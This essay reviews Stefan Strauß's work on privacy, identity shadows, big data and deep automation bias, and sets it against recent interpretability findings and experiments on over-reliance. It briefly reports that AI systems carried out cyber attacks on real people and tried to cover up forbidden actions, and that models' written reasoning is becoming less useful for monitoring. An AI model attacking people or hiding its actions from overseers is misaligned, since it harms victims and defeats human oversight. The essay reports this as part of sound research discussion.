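# Stefan Strauß on deep automation bias and the opacity of deep learning

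## Stefan Strauß and his work on privacy, identity and surveillance

Stefan Strauß is a researcher at the Institute of Technology Assessment (ITA) of the Austrian Academy of Sciences in Vienna. He studies how information technology and society affect each other, and his focus has moved from electronic government and privacy to big data and artificial intelligence. He argues that when people inclined to trust AI use systems that are hard to understand, they create a risk to society that he calls deep automation bias. He came to that argument after a decade of work on digital identity.

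According to ITA, Strauß took a diploma in business informatics at the Johannes Kepler University in Linz in 2007, with a thesis on e-government and electronic democracy. He worked as a web and software engineer until 2008 and has been at the institute since then. TU Wien awarded him a doctorate in 2018. His title is given as Senior Academy Scientist in an interview with Austria's public employment service (AMS), *KI nimmt Arbeit nicht ab, sondern gestaltet diese um* ("AI does not take work away but reshapes it"), and the staff list on ITA's *Direktoren* page still included him in July 2026. His recent publications deal with AI at work and in teaching. ITA's *Artificial Intelligence and the Shaping of Democracy* lists a February 2026 article in the journal *SWS-Rundschau* on knowledge work and critical AI literacy, and a teaching unit from the same month on what counts as AI.

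Technology assessment is research on how technologies affect society, meant to inform politics and the public. An engineer who tests an identity card asks whether the chip is secure. A technology assessor also asks who will demand the card, for what purpose, and what happens to people who would rather not show it. The card's effects depend on more than its design, because a card that only the tax office reads affects people differently from one they are also asked for in libraries and chat rooms. The research often leads to advice. Strauß's publications, as listed by ITA, include a project for the European Parliament on cloud computing and social networks. It produced sixteen options for policy makers, including support for open encryption methods and a European data protection board.

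Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without questioning it. For example, a clerk might reject an application without opening the file because the software flagged it, or miss an obvious forgery because the software didn't.

### The control dilemma

Around 2010 many European governments were introducing electronic identity systems so that citizens could prove online who they were. Strauß had helped study the Austrian system in 2008 and 2009, through 20 interviews with people involved in e-government, a reading of official documents and technical specifications, and tests of the system as a user. In *The Limits of Control*, Strauß (2011) describes a general problem with such systems that he calls the control dilemma, in which an attempt to make up for a loss of control may lead to a further loss. People lose track of the data about them that circulate online.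 Identity management is meant to give them back some control by making transactions safer and identity fraud harder. But once there is a reliable way to identify people, more services ask for it, and people can stay anonymous less often.

Austria is a demanding test of this idea because its system was among the more careful in Europe. At the time, each citizen had a unique number in the Central Register of Residents, but the card held only an encrypted version of it, the sourcePIN. Belgium, by contrast, stored the citizen's unique identifier directly on the card. Austrian public services used numbers derived from the sourcePIN. When a citizen logged in to a tax service, for example, the system used an irreversible cryptographic function to derive a number that was valid only for the tax sector. There were 26 such sectors, including health and education, and each person had a different number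 in each. An authority could store only the numbers of its own sector or those it had permission to use. In principle, an official with a list of tax numbers could not look up the same people in the health records.

Strauß describes two ways around this separation. The first uses the number for delivery, one of the 26 sectors, which covered sending verdicts and other official documents. Because almost every public service delivers something, almost every authority could process the same delivery number for the same person, and critics suspected that officials could use it to link records across sectors. The second is to match files by name, address and date of birth, which nearly every service also asked for. Two offices that hold these details can do this however good the cryptography is. The citizen had no say in which pseudonym the system used or which data a service processed.

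He calls the data that make such matching possible the "identity shadow". It includes everything in a digital environment that someone can use to re-identify a person beyond that person's control, such as postcodes, e-mail addresses and technical traces like the card number, the IP address (the number that identifies a device on a network) and the browser history. Operators keep log files to detect misuse of the electronic identity, but these files also enlarge the shadow, because a complete log is a profile of everything the holder has done with that identity.

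The shadow also grows through function creep, the use of identification for purposes its designers did not intend. Strauß gives the example of electronic identity cards that people in various countries already used for public libraries, public transport, chat rooms and online games. Once enough services require a card, it can become compulsory in practice even if it is legally voluntary.

The claim that two offices can match files on names and birth dates is strong because it follows from the design. The point about the delivery number is weaker, since Strauß reports a suspicion about what authorities could do but no instance of one doing it. The claim that electronic identity will make anonymity the exception is a prediction based on examples of spread, without any measurement of how often people had to identify themselves before and after.

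Strauß first proposes keeping records separate, including in back-office databases, because otherwise, he writes, the protection is "rather cosmetic". He also wants users to be able to create and manage their own pseudonyms. He considers expiry dates for personal data, but concedes that Vanish, an experimental system for self-destructing data, had known weaknesses and that many applications cannot let their data expire. His proposals on transparency matter most for his later work. He argues that citizens should be able to see who used their data and why, and the Belgian system already showed them which agencies had opened their records. But an individual cannot verify what happens inside a government database, so Strauß wants institutions such as privacy organisations to have tools to draw random samples from registers and check that records are kept separate.

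### Social networks and the typology of identity information

A state can at least keep tax and health data apart by law, but social networks have no comparable separation. In a 2013 article that ITA summarises on its website, Strauß and his institute colleague Michael Nentwich argued that such networks merge contexts that used to be separate, online and offline. The "social graph", a map of who is connected to whom, exposes people's relationships. Social plugins, the network's buttons on other companies' websites, link the traces a person leaves outside the network to those inside it. Both advertisers and security authorities are interested in this information.

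This makes it hard to say which information a privacy check should cover, which is the problem his doctoral thesis addresses. A privacy impact assessment is a procedure for finding out how a system affects people's privacy, ideally before anyone uses it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires one where data processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk. In *Chasing shadows*, Strauß (2017) found the existing aids too coarse. One well-known list distinguishes seven types of privacy, such as privacy of communication and privacy of location. A smartphone touches nearly all of them, so an assessor learns little about it from the list. The legal scholar Daniel Solove had catalogued activities that harm privacy, with identification as one entry among many. Strauß objects that most of the other entries presuppose identification, because nobody can blackmail or profile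 a person without information that points to that person. The information need not include a name, as long as it singles someone out.

Strauß therefore starts from identifiability and sorts identity information along four dimensions. In each, he separates information that describes the person from information that arises through the use of a technology. His main addition is the examples of the second kind, because assessors easily overlook information that nobody entered.

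| Dimension | Information about the person | Information from the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial (who someone is) | name, fingerprint | username, IP address, a phone's serial number |
| Spatio-temporal (where and when) | date of birth, home address | time of login, location data |
| Relational (connections) | employer, family, friends | browser plugins, installed fonts, social logins |
| Interactional (what someone does) | interests, religious beliefs | posts, length of calls, typing patterns |

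The combination of installed fonts, screen resolution and other settings can be rare enough to recognise one browser among many, even though the fonts alone look harmless. A smart electricity meter shows how the columns work together. The supplier holds the customer's name and address, and the meter adds its device number and a time stamp for each reading. From the pattern of readings, the supplier may be able to infer when people are at home and how many computers or washing machines they run, although the customer never disclosed this.

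In the assessment, a team first checks whether the system processes any information that refers to a person. Unless it clearly does not, the team lists the organisations and sub-systems involved, follows the information from collection to deletion, and records which of the eight kinds occur. To judge the risks, the team then examines how long the data last, how easily someone can link them to other data, and whether they allow someone to trace a person's movements. It compares these risks with the existing protections, adds more where a risk is not yet addressed, and writes a report that others can audit.

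The typology creates no new legal category, because the GDPR's definition of personal data already covers indirect identification. It is useful as a checklist, and there was some need for one. Strauß notes that French guidance treated IP addresses as personal data, while a British guide did not consider them. The categories are less distinct than the table suggests. In his own example of an e-mail program, message content appears as both personal and technical information. He left empirical testing to later research, so the thesis provides no evidence on whether two teams would classify the same system alike, or whether they would find risks that other methods miss.

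In *Wachsende Identitätsschatten* ("Growing identity shadows"), a short German article on the typology, Strauß (2018) granted that the relational and interactional kinds of technical information can overlap. He also narrowed the claim, noting that an IP address is not a privacy problem of an application that never records it. His broader complaint was that ordinary use of a technology keeps producing new identifiers, and that this "identifiability by default" works against privacy by design, the principle that engineers should build protection in from the start. Strauß reworked the thesis into a book for Routledge's New Security Studies series in 2019.

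### Datafication and the promise of prediction

Strauß's identity papers cover what others can find out about a person. In his work on big data, he considers whether what they find is true. In *Datafication and the Seductive Power of Uncertainty*, Strauß (2015) examined datafication, the turning of parts of everyday life into data that machines can process. He argued that big data software mostly recognises patterns and calculates probabilities, so somebody still has to work out what a pattern means. He was disputing the belief that, with enough data, an analyst needs only correlations and no interpretation. For example, nobody would base a policy on the almost perfect correlation between US spending on science and suicides by hanging, strangulation and suffocation.

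Other errors are harder to spot. Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of influenza from search terms, overestimated it by more than 50 per cent in the 2011/12 and 2012/13 seasons. The genetics company 23andMe told a customer that he had two mutations typical of limb-girdle muscular dystrophy, a disease that paralyses and often kills. The mutations were real, but the software had missed that they lay in different genes. The customer found the mistake by going through his own genetic data, which few patients could do.

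In the paper's most interesting case, nobody can say whether there was an error. Data analysis suggested that a patient with unusual lupus symptoms was prone to blood clots. The doctor prescribed a drug against clotting, and no clot formed. Either the drug worked or the danger had never existed. Strauß generalises that once people act to prevent a predicted event, they can hardly verify the prediction. As complexity and automation grow, correcting errors may come to take more effort than living with them. He calls the resulting condition "normalized uncertainty". It resembles automation bias, but its cause is the effort of checking rather than a habit of mind.

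Strauß goes too far when he writes that the future remains unpredictable with or without big data. Researchers can't test a medical forecast on one patient, but they can test it by comparing many treated and untreated patients. Similarly, the failure of Google Flu Trends came to light because health authorities count flu cases independently. His worry is better founded where no such comparison exists. Police in Memphis used IBM software to predict where crime was likely. If officers patrol a flagged street and nothing happens, they cannot tell from that street alone whether they prevented a crime or followed a false alarm. Data do lose their original context when analysts aggregate them, but his analogy with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle adds little, because this loss has nothing to do with quantum mechanics.

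Strauß wrote about big data and security in "Big Data – within the tides of securitisation?", his 2018 chapter in the collection *The politics and policies of big data*. Securitisation is a way of governing that treats security as a permanent task and ties it to political aims. He argues that big data's promise of prediction suits authorities who want to act before anything has happened, though he does not consider big data a surveillance technology in itself. Such prevention has no natural end point and always gives authorities a reason to collect more data. Much of the harm from mistakes falls on the people in the data. In the 2015 paper he had cited reports that the US National Security Agency's XKeyscore software might class users of the privacy tool Tor as terrorists, a judgement they would have had little chance to see or contest.

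Across these papers, people understand less and less about how institutions' systems treat them, even as the institutions learn more about people. What keeps people from understanding the systems changes, however. In the Austrian identity system, the back office was hidden, and an authority willing to open its registers and logs could have shown an inspector what it did with the data. With big data, Strauß locates the difficulty in the analysis itself, which even the organisation that runs it may lack the skill and resources to check. Access to the records therefore no longer guarantees an explanation, and his 2018 paper on deep learning starts from this problem.

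## The 2018 paper: how deep learning becomes opaque and why that matters

In July 2018 Strauß extended his doubts about big data to machine learning in *From Big Data to Deep Learning*. He treats AI as closely related to big data because both search for patterns and calculate probabilities. He sees the main difference as the degree of automation, since big data software is meant to help people make decisions and AI is meant to automate them. An insurance analyst who notices that claims cluster in one district can still ask why, but if software sets the premium, nobody may ask until a customer complains. Strauß allows that the distinction is less sharp in practice, because many AI systems also only advise.

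### Learned features and written rules

Machine learning software learns from examples how to do a task. In older forms, engineers usually decided which features of the data mattered. Deep learning software finds the features itself by passing the data through many layers of an artificial neural network.

Segessenmann, Stadelmann and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing deep learning*, explain this with handwritten digits. An image of 28 by 28 pixels enters the network as 784 numbers, one for the shade of each pixel. Each unit in the next layer multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a function that works roughly like a threshold. The results feed the following layer. The last layer has ten units, whose values represent the probability of each digit from 0 to 9. The weights are random at first, so the answers are too. During training, an algorithm called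 backpropagation calculates how a change in each weight would affect the error, and the training software adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. After many examples, the network can usually classify digits it has never processed before, although no engineer has specified that an eight has two loops.

Every step in a neural network's computation is simple arithmetic, and an engineer can print out every weight, but no single weight explains why the network calls an image an eight. Even a small network with 784 inputs, one layer of 100 units and 10 outputs has 784 × 100 + 100 × 10 = 79,400 weights. GoogLeNet, an image recognition network that Strauß mentions, has 22 layers. He concludes that because the software develops the features automatically, people find it harder to tell how they arose and whether the output is plausible. He quotes Joel Dudley, who built such models for medicine,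 as admitting that "we don't know how they work".

Strauß contrasts this with rule-based systems, in which programmers write the rules the software follows. A tax program may contain thousands of rules that baffle its users, but an expert who doubts a result can trace it to the rule that produced it. He argues that such systems are complex but predictable, and therefore verifiable. However, only people with access to a system can verify it. The Austrian identity system followed written rules, but citizens still couldn't check what happened in the back office.

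In *Deep Automation Bias*, Strauß (2021) uses aircraft to illustrate the contrast. A conventional autopilot usually follows rules and gives pilots the information to judge whether the plane is flying correctly. He imagines a deep learning autopilot that constantly recalculates the best route and leaves the pilots no effective way to intervene. They would lag behind its decisions, and their corrections would conflict with its next ones, so even a perfect explanation would not help them.

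The imagined autopilot is hard to understand, keeps changing and cannot be overruled. Strauß tends to treat these as one problem, but a system can have one of these traits without the others. Developers often fix a network's weights after training. The network is then as stable as a rule-based program until they release a new version, but fixing the weights does not make it easier to explain. Developers can also measure how often it is wrong without knowing why. *CAIL* (2024), Strauß's report on AI at work, makes this harder to see by classing deep learning as a form of unsupervised learning, which works without known correct answers. As Segessenmann and colleagues point out, most of deep learning's successes up to 2023 came from supervised learning, in which developers have correct answers to compare the output with.

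### ELIZA and Tay

Deep automation bias also depends on people's readiness to trust machines. Strauß's main example of this is ELIZA, a program the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. It could play a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. If someone typed that their leg hurt, it asked why they said their leg hurt. Weizenbaum meant this as a parody and was shocked when some psychologists considered using it for therapy. The ELIZA effect is the tendency to assume, without noticing, that a computer behaves as it does for the same reasons a human would.

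ELIZA misled people even though it was a simple program that any programmer could have read line by line, so misplaced trust does not require opacity. Opacity may still remove one way of correcting that trust, since a sceptic could show ELIZA's users how it worked but cannot do the same with a large neural network.

Strauß uses Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, to show that the input to a learning system can change how the whole system behaves, and that outsiders can exploit this. Tay soon posted racist and sexist messages, including praise of Hitler. Microsoft apologised and attributed some of the replies to the way users had interacted with the chatbot. The case supports his point about manipulation well, but it is poor evidence that people trust such systems too much, because the public noticed the failure at once.

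Strauß also tried three chatbots. One claimed to be an eight-year-old boy and later a middle-aged woman called Tatyana. It said its programming prevented it from killing, yet it did not treat injuring people as forbidden, although it could define the word. These conversations provide little evidence about deep learning, because two of the three bots, Alicebot and Mitsuku, relied on hand-written response patterns and so belonged with the rule-based systems that he considers verifiable.

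### Quality, accountability and autonomy

Strauß derives three problems from the combination of opaque systems and trusting users. One is the poor quality of machine learning. A system trained on bad data gives bad results, so companies look for better data, often from people who do not know they are supplying it. For example, when a website asks visitors to prove they are human by picking out street signs in pictures, their clicks also help train image recognition. Strauß does not think better data would be enough, because any such system still reduces its subject to something computable, which he regards as an ethical problem when the subject is a person.

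Another problem is missing accountability. If nobody can say how a system reached its result, it is hard to show that the result was wrong or who should answer for it. Speed makes this worse, because the system usually computes faster than its user can follow. Strauß adds that people who cannot check a machine are tempted to trust that it works. Opacity could just as well have the opposite effect, since some people distrust what they cannot understand. The paper offers no experiment that would settle this psychological question.

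The last is a conflict between human and machine autonomy. Strauß uses autonomy in Kant's sense, in which a person governs herself and acts only on principles she could want everyone to follow. A machine that acts without supervision is "autonomous" in a much weaker sense, because it follows no such principle. When people hand decisions to it, they give up some of their own autonomy, and no other moral agent takes over the responsibility.

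His most concrete evidence comes from a Champions League football match in Wales, where police compared faces in the crowd with a list of wanted people. The system reported 2,470 possible matches, of which 2,297 were false and 173 correct. Strauß gives an error rate of 92 per cent, though 2,297 out of 2,470 is 93 per cent. This is the share of alerts that were wrong, not the share of scanned faces that the software misjudged. If the cameras had scanned 100,000 people who were not on the list, for example, 2,297 false alerts would mean that the system had wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of them. When very few people in a crowd are wanted, even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false alerts than correct ones. Neither percentage measures how many wanted people the cameras missed.

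The example is a strong reason to check alerts, since an officer who believed every one would have been wrong more than nine times out of ten, but it does not show that officers failed to check. Somebody must have compared the alerts with the people concerned in order to count the false ones, and this was possible without knowing how the network worked. Strauß himself objects more to the threat that facial recognition poses to privacy, and therefore to democracy, and says that false alerts are not the main problem. Greater accuracy would not reduce that threat, because a system that never made a mistake could identify every demonstrator in a square.

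### Normalisation and intelligentia obscura

Besides individual errors, Strauß fears a slow change he calls the "normalisation" of society. Computers work best with things already expressed as numbers or categories, so organisations that want to automate have a reason to rearrange their work, and the people in it, to suit the computer. Emotion, intuition and creativity fit badly, so they count for less or are reduced to a score. One example he mentions is the automated telephone helpline. A caller whose problem matches none of the options has to describe it as something else, so the company's records show only problems of the expected kinds.

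The mechanism is plausible, and bureaucracies were sorting people into categories long before AI. But Strauß offered no way to measure how far normalisation has gone or to separate AI's effect from that of ordinary forms and targets. He acknowledged that there was little research on how autonomous software affects human thinking and called for more.

Strauß uses the term "intelligentia obscura", roughly "obscure intelligence", for what this could lead to, which is AI that affects people in ways nobody can verify or control. People would become more transparent and predictable to machines while the machines became more opaque to them. The paper's title contrasts this with "strong AI", the old goal of a machine with human-like general intelligence. Strauß thinks that goal is misleading and probably unattainable, but the danger he describes does not depend on it, because a machine that understands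 nothing can still run a credit system that nobody can check.

### How much researchers can now explain

Since 2018, interpretability has grown into a research field that studies what happens inside neural networks. Its results are directly relevant to Strauß's claim that even experts may be unable to understand these systems.

Researchers can now read some of what a model represents between its input and its output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe Anthropic's Jacobian lens, a technique for finding which concepts a language model represents at its intermediate layers. To name the capital of the US state that contains Dallas, for example, a model might first have to arrive at Texas, a word that need not appear in its answer. The lens is meant to reveal such steps. It uses Jacobians, tables of how strongly small changes in one set of numbers affect another, and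 averages them over many positions in a text. Some positions are so noisy that they spoil the average. An improved version sorts the model's internal states into clusters, calculates a separate Jacobian for each, and gives little or no weight to clusters that produce poor readings. It recovers intermediate steps more reliably, but it still has to filter out spurious words afterwards.

A list of concepts is much less than a full account of how the model reached its answer, and leading teams have become less ambitious about providing a full account. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to methods that help with specific safety problems. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team made a similar shift. The team had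 long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts. It now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved.

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives supervisors another source of insight, but this source is getting weaker. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

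Strauß was therefore right that the people who build a deep learning system may be unable to explain a particular result, and after eight years of research this is still true of the most capable models. But he was wrong to suggest that nothing can be verified. Specialists with access to a model's internals can answer some questions about it, though this is of little use to an office worker or a patient who only gets the output. People can also sometimes verify an output completely even though the system that produced it remains opaque, as recent work in mathematics shows.

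### New knowledge and complex tasks

In 2018 Strauß wrote that even a high-performance computer cannot gain "any real knowledge or intelligence". He argued that what looks like learning is statistics, which works for chess or image recognition but not necessarily in a world too complex for any model. In his 2024 report he added that AI cannot produce new knowledge and only combines existing information in new ways. He also wrote that AI was, "at least currently", suited to routine tasks and hardly to complex ones, where no one can specify the steps to a solution in advance.

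On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about what computers can calculate efficiently. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains the result in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables, both quantities still add up the same products, but the determinant gives some of them a minus sign. These signs make many terms cancel, so the determinant can be calculated quickly. The conjecture was that no comparably fast method exists for the permanent.

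"Fast" here means that the number of additions and multiplications grows no faster than some fixed power of the table's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*¹⁰. Any such power *n*ᵏ equals exp(*k* log *n*). Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least about exp(*c* (log *n*)^(4/3)) operations, for some positive constant *c*. Since *c* (log *n*)^(4/3) eventually exceeds *k* log *n* however large *k* is, no fixed power is enough. OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both proofs come with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

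This was a complex task by Strauß's definition, because nobody could have written down the route to the solution. Mathematicians had built a research programme, geometric complexity theory, to attack a closely related question, but the proofs take a more direct route without it. According to 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* ("Two AI companies announce proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day"), the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur judged that the advance went far beyond mathematicians' earlier techniques. Aaronson also describes a new algorithm for finding the cheapest set of links that connects all points of a network, which settled a question open for decades. Its three human authors report that AI generated the main ideas, which they then verified and simplified.

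Strauß's claim about new knowledge can still hold, but only because of how he defines knowledge. He adopts a definition from management research, in which knowledge is information combined with experience, context, interpretation and reflection. He argues that AI has no experience and cannot reflect, so nothing it produces can be knowledge. On this view, the proofs were information until a mathematician understood them. The same report mentions the AI-aided discovery of protein structures that led to the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, without treating it as a conflict. But no discovery could refute a claim defined this way, so it doesn't help a company predict which tasks AI will be able to do. And if combining existing information doesn't count as producing something new, most human proofs don't produce anything new either.

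The claim about complex tasks was a hedged forecast, and events have overtaken it. Strauß looked at whether someone could formalise the way to a solution, but for VP ≠ VNP people could formalise how to check one. Much of the office work he studied is different, because there is no equivalent of the proof checker Lean for deciding whether a patient should have an operation or whether a report gives a fair picture.

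Strauß's case for human oversight depends only on people being unable to follow how a system works, tending to trust it, and bearing the consequences when it is wrong. The case holds if machines are capable, and greater ability may even strengthen it, since users have less reason to check a system that is nearly always right and are less practised at checking when an error comes. Capable machines would, however, defeat the argument that people will stay in charge because only they can do the difficult work.

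### Control and machine ethics

Strauß takes the dangers of AI seriously, but his emphasis has varied. In 2018 he told those who thought the warnings exaggerated that it is hard to imagine self-improving machines under human control. In the 2021 paper he wrote that serious risks needed tackling to keep AI from becoming "one of the most severe technological threats to society ever". By 2024 he was listing technology entrepreneurs' warnings of a danger to all humanity, which he did not call false, among the causes of a polarised debate. He said the great hopes and fears in this debate make it harder to deal with AI realistically.

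In the 2018 paper, Strauß moves too quickly from software that finds its own features to machines that program themselves. A network that adjusts its weights in training does not redesign itself or escape its developers' control by doing so. But developers can lose control of a system even if it cannot improve itself. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber attacks on real people and systems and have tried to cover up forbidden actions.

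Strauß considers it misleading and risky to respond to such behaviour by training machines to act ethically. He argues that any ethics built into a machine would be a feeble model of ethical rules, because even the most sophisticated AI "cannot judge but only compute".

Developers have tried it anyway, with some success. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) presents a document setting out the values the company wants its model to have, and why. Anthropic uses it in training and says it directly shapes the model's behaviour, though not always reliably. Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested such methods on older Claude models. When they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour in a test with fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training it directly on cases like those in the test also improved its test score, but not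 its behaviour in separate audits. Lindsey writes that alignment training, which is meant to give models intended values and behaviour, "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change it only in narrow contexts.

These experiments measure what a model does. Strauß denies that it judges, meaning that it weighs reasons like a person who can answer for the decision, and no test score can show whether he is right. Anthropic uses words like "virtue" and "wisdom" in *Claude’s Constitution* because it expects the model's reasoning to draw on human concepts, so its vocabulary doesn't settle the question either. But Strauß offers little argument for his view. He says that machines remain machines whatever they can do, which will not persuade anyone who thinks judgement could be a kind of computation.

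Behaviour matters to the people affected whether or not there is judgement behind it, so Strauß is too quick to dismiss the training. The finding that the training generalises poorly is a better argument than the one he made. Even if a model behaves well in the situations its developers tested, a user in a different situation has reason to check what it does.

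## Deep automation bias: its causes and the evidence for it

Strauß coined the term deep automation bias in 2018, in *From Big Data to Deep Learning*, and returned to it in two articles in 2021. "Deep Automation Bias: How to Tackle a Wicked Problem of AI?", published that April in *Big Data and Cognitive Computing*, gives the fuller account. *Don't let me be misunderstood*, published later that year in a technology assessment journal, describes the mismatch between a system's behaviour and people's use of it as a key trigger of bias and other risks to society.

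Ordinary automation bias can be as harmless as trusting a translation program too much. Deep automation bias is the same tendency made worse by AI that is complex, opaque and hard to predict. It combines people's tendency to trust machines, which the ELIZA effect suggests, with the difficulty even experts have in checking how these systems work. Strauß calls it a meta-risk because it creates other risks. For example, if nobody questions a system's output, discrimination in that output can continue unnoticed.

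He describes a vicious circle in which the two halves reinforce each other. Suppose a bank's software starts rejecting loans in a pattern that the staff can't understand. They can't check it, so some of their decisions become unreliable. They adapt to the software rather than switch it off, and steer customers towards the kinds of application it accepts. After some years the bank employs nobody who can assess a loan without it. The bank then tolerates the errors and buys the next version, which may be even harder to check.

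Trust plays little part in the last steps of this circle, because the bank keeps the software only because it has no alternative. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, do not count such cases as automation bias. They cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not consider risk-assessment software particularly reliable but preferred to use it because it lowered their own professional risk. Since these judges already doubt the software, changing their behavior would require changing their incentives rather than warning them against trusting machines.

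It is unclear whether other researchers have adopted Strauß's term "deep automation bias". Jovchevski and colleagues write only of "automation bias", as do the researchers who ran the recent experiments described below.

### The factor model

Strauß's 2021 model has two overlapping circles, one for the system's behaviour and one for the user's practices. Each circle contains three factors, each with a counterpart in the other. A doctor who uses software to estimate a patient's stroke risk can illustrate these factors.

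Strauß pairs the system's usability with the user's skills. A clear display does little good if the doctor doesn't know whether "20 per cent" refers to this year or to a lifetime. He pairs the quality of the data and the learning method with the user's resources and experience. If the developers trained the software mainly on younger patients, the doctor needs time and practice to notice that its estimate for an 85-year-old is too low. He also pairs transparency with problem awareness. The software may list the values behind its estimate, but the list only helps a doctor who suspects there could be an error.

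Uncertainty connects the two circles. The model's two bad outcomes are overreliance, in which the doctor accepts a wrong estimate, and loss of control, in which she can't check or override it. The risk rises with the mismatch between the system's behaviour and the user's practices.

The model has no measure of mismatch and gives the factors no weights, so a hospital could use it as a list of questions, but not to decide whether better software or more time for each patient would reduce the risk more. The model also doesn't distinguish mismatches that lead to too much trust from those that lead to too little, although automation bias involves only too much trust. A doctor who wrongly believes that the software guesses at random misunderstands it badly, but she will ignore good advice rather than follow bad advice.

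Strauß's autopilot example shows that the two outcomes can occur separately. With a conventional, rule-based autopilot, the main danger is overreliance, which he thinks training and good design can reduce. People can rely too much on even simple technology. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which pilots in a simulator dealt with an engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly recommended shutting down the engine that was not on fire, and 75 per cent of the pilots using it did so, compared with 25 per cent of those using a traditional checklist.

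In the imagined self-adapting version, the autopilot defeats the pilots' corrections by constantly recalculating, so a pilot who distrusted it completely would be as helpless as one who trusted it. This is a serious design fault rather than a bias, and teaching pilots to be more sceptical would not fix it.

### Is it a wicked problem?

Strauß calls deep automation bias a wicked problem, a term that the design theorist Horst Rittel and the planning scholar Melvin Webber popularised in 1973 when writing about public planning. A city government that wants to reduce crime cannot calculate the answer the way an engineer can calculate whether a bridge will carry a lorry. It must first decide whether the problem is poverty, policing or street lighting, and that decision largely determines what it will do. Rittel and Webber listed ten properties of wicked problems, including that they have no definitive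 formulation, that there is no point at which the work is finished, and that every attempt to solve one is a "one shot" operation with no room for trial and error.

Deep automation bias lacks a definitive formulation. When a doctor follows a system's wrong estimate, a software developer may blame the data, a manager may blame the doctor's training, and the doctor may blame her workload. Each explanation leads to a different remedy, and all three may be partly right.

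One of the ten properties, the lack of room for trial and error, fits deep automation bias poorly. A hospital can test software on old cases with known outcomes, try it on one ward and withdraw it if it does harm. Researchers can also deliberately give people wrong advice and count how many follow it. The property applies better to the people affected, since a patient who receives the wrong treatment may not get a second chance, and to changes that are hard to reverse, such as the bank's loss of its loan experts. Strauß concedes that engineers could reject some of the properties, and he recommends the list mainly to planners and decision-makers. For them, the label is a useful warning against purely technical repairs, but it should not be taken to mean that the problem can't be measured or reduced.

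### Learning methods and degrees of automation

Strauß also argues that the learning method partly determines how prone a system is to deep automation bias. He rates supervised learning as less automated than unsupervised learning, deep learning or reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trying actions and receiving rewards. He rates deep learning as the most automated because it can include algorithms that optimise themselves.

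These categories overlap, since much deep learning is supervised. More importantly, the learning method does not determine how much a system automates. A hospital can use the same image recognition network to mark suspicious areas for a radiologist or to send patients home without a radiologist looking at their scans.

The ranking also assumes that deep learning systems keep changing in use, as Tay did, but many have fixed weights. Strauß's worry still applies to these in a weaker form, because vendors release new versions. A translator who has learned which idioms a program gets wrong may find after an update that it handles those well but, without warning, makes new mistakes elsewhere.

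### Do people follow wrong advice?

Strauß draws his list of human causes from earlier research, including two reviews from medical informatics. The list includes inexperience, lack of confidence, time pressure, high workload and a lack of ways to check the system's output. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) distinguished errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system gave no alert. Lyell and Coiera (2016) found that automation bias also occurs when people have only one task, so divided attention cannot fully explain it.

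Recent experiments confirm that people follow wrong advice from AI, but the rates vary greatly. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US military academy West Point with 702 young people with a university background from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, when participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the others in 9.0 per cent. These percentages seem to include trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the others,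 after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach and colleagues studied 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images with and without AI. The study classed each estimate as above or below 25 per cent. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, the experts abandoned their own judgement for the AI's. This introduced a mistake more often (38 cases, or about 7 per cent of assessments with AI) than it corrected one (29 cases).

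Some of the experimental evidence may exaggerate the problem. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Someone paid per task has a good reason to accept the system's suggestion and move on. The four studies that did not find automation bias all tested experts on tasks suited to their work.

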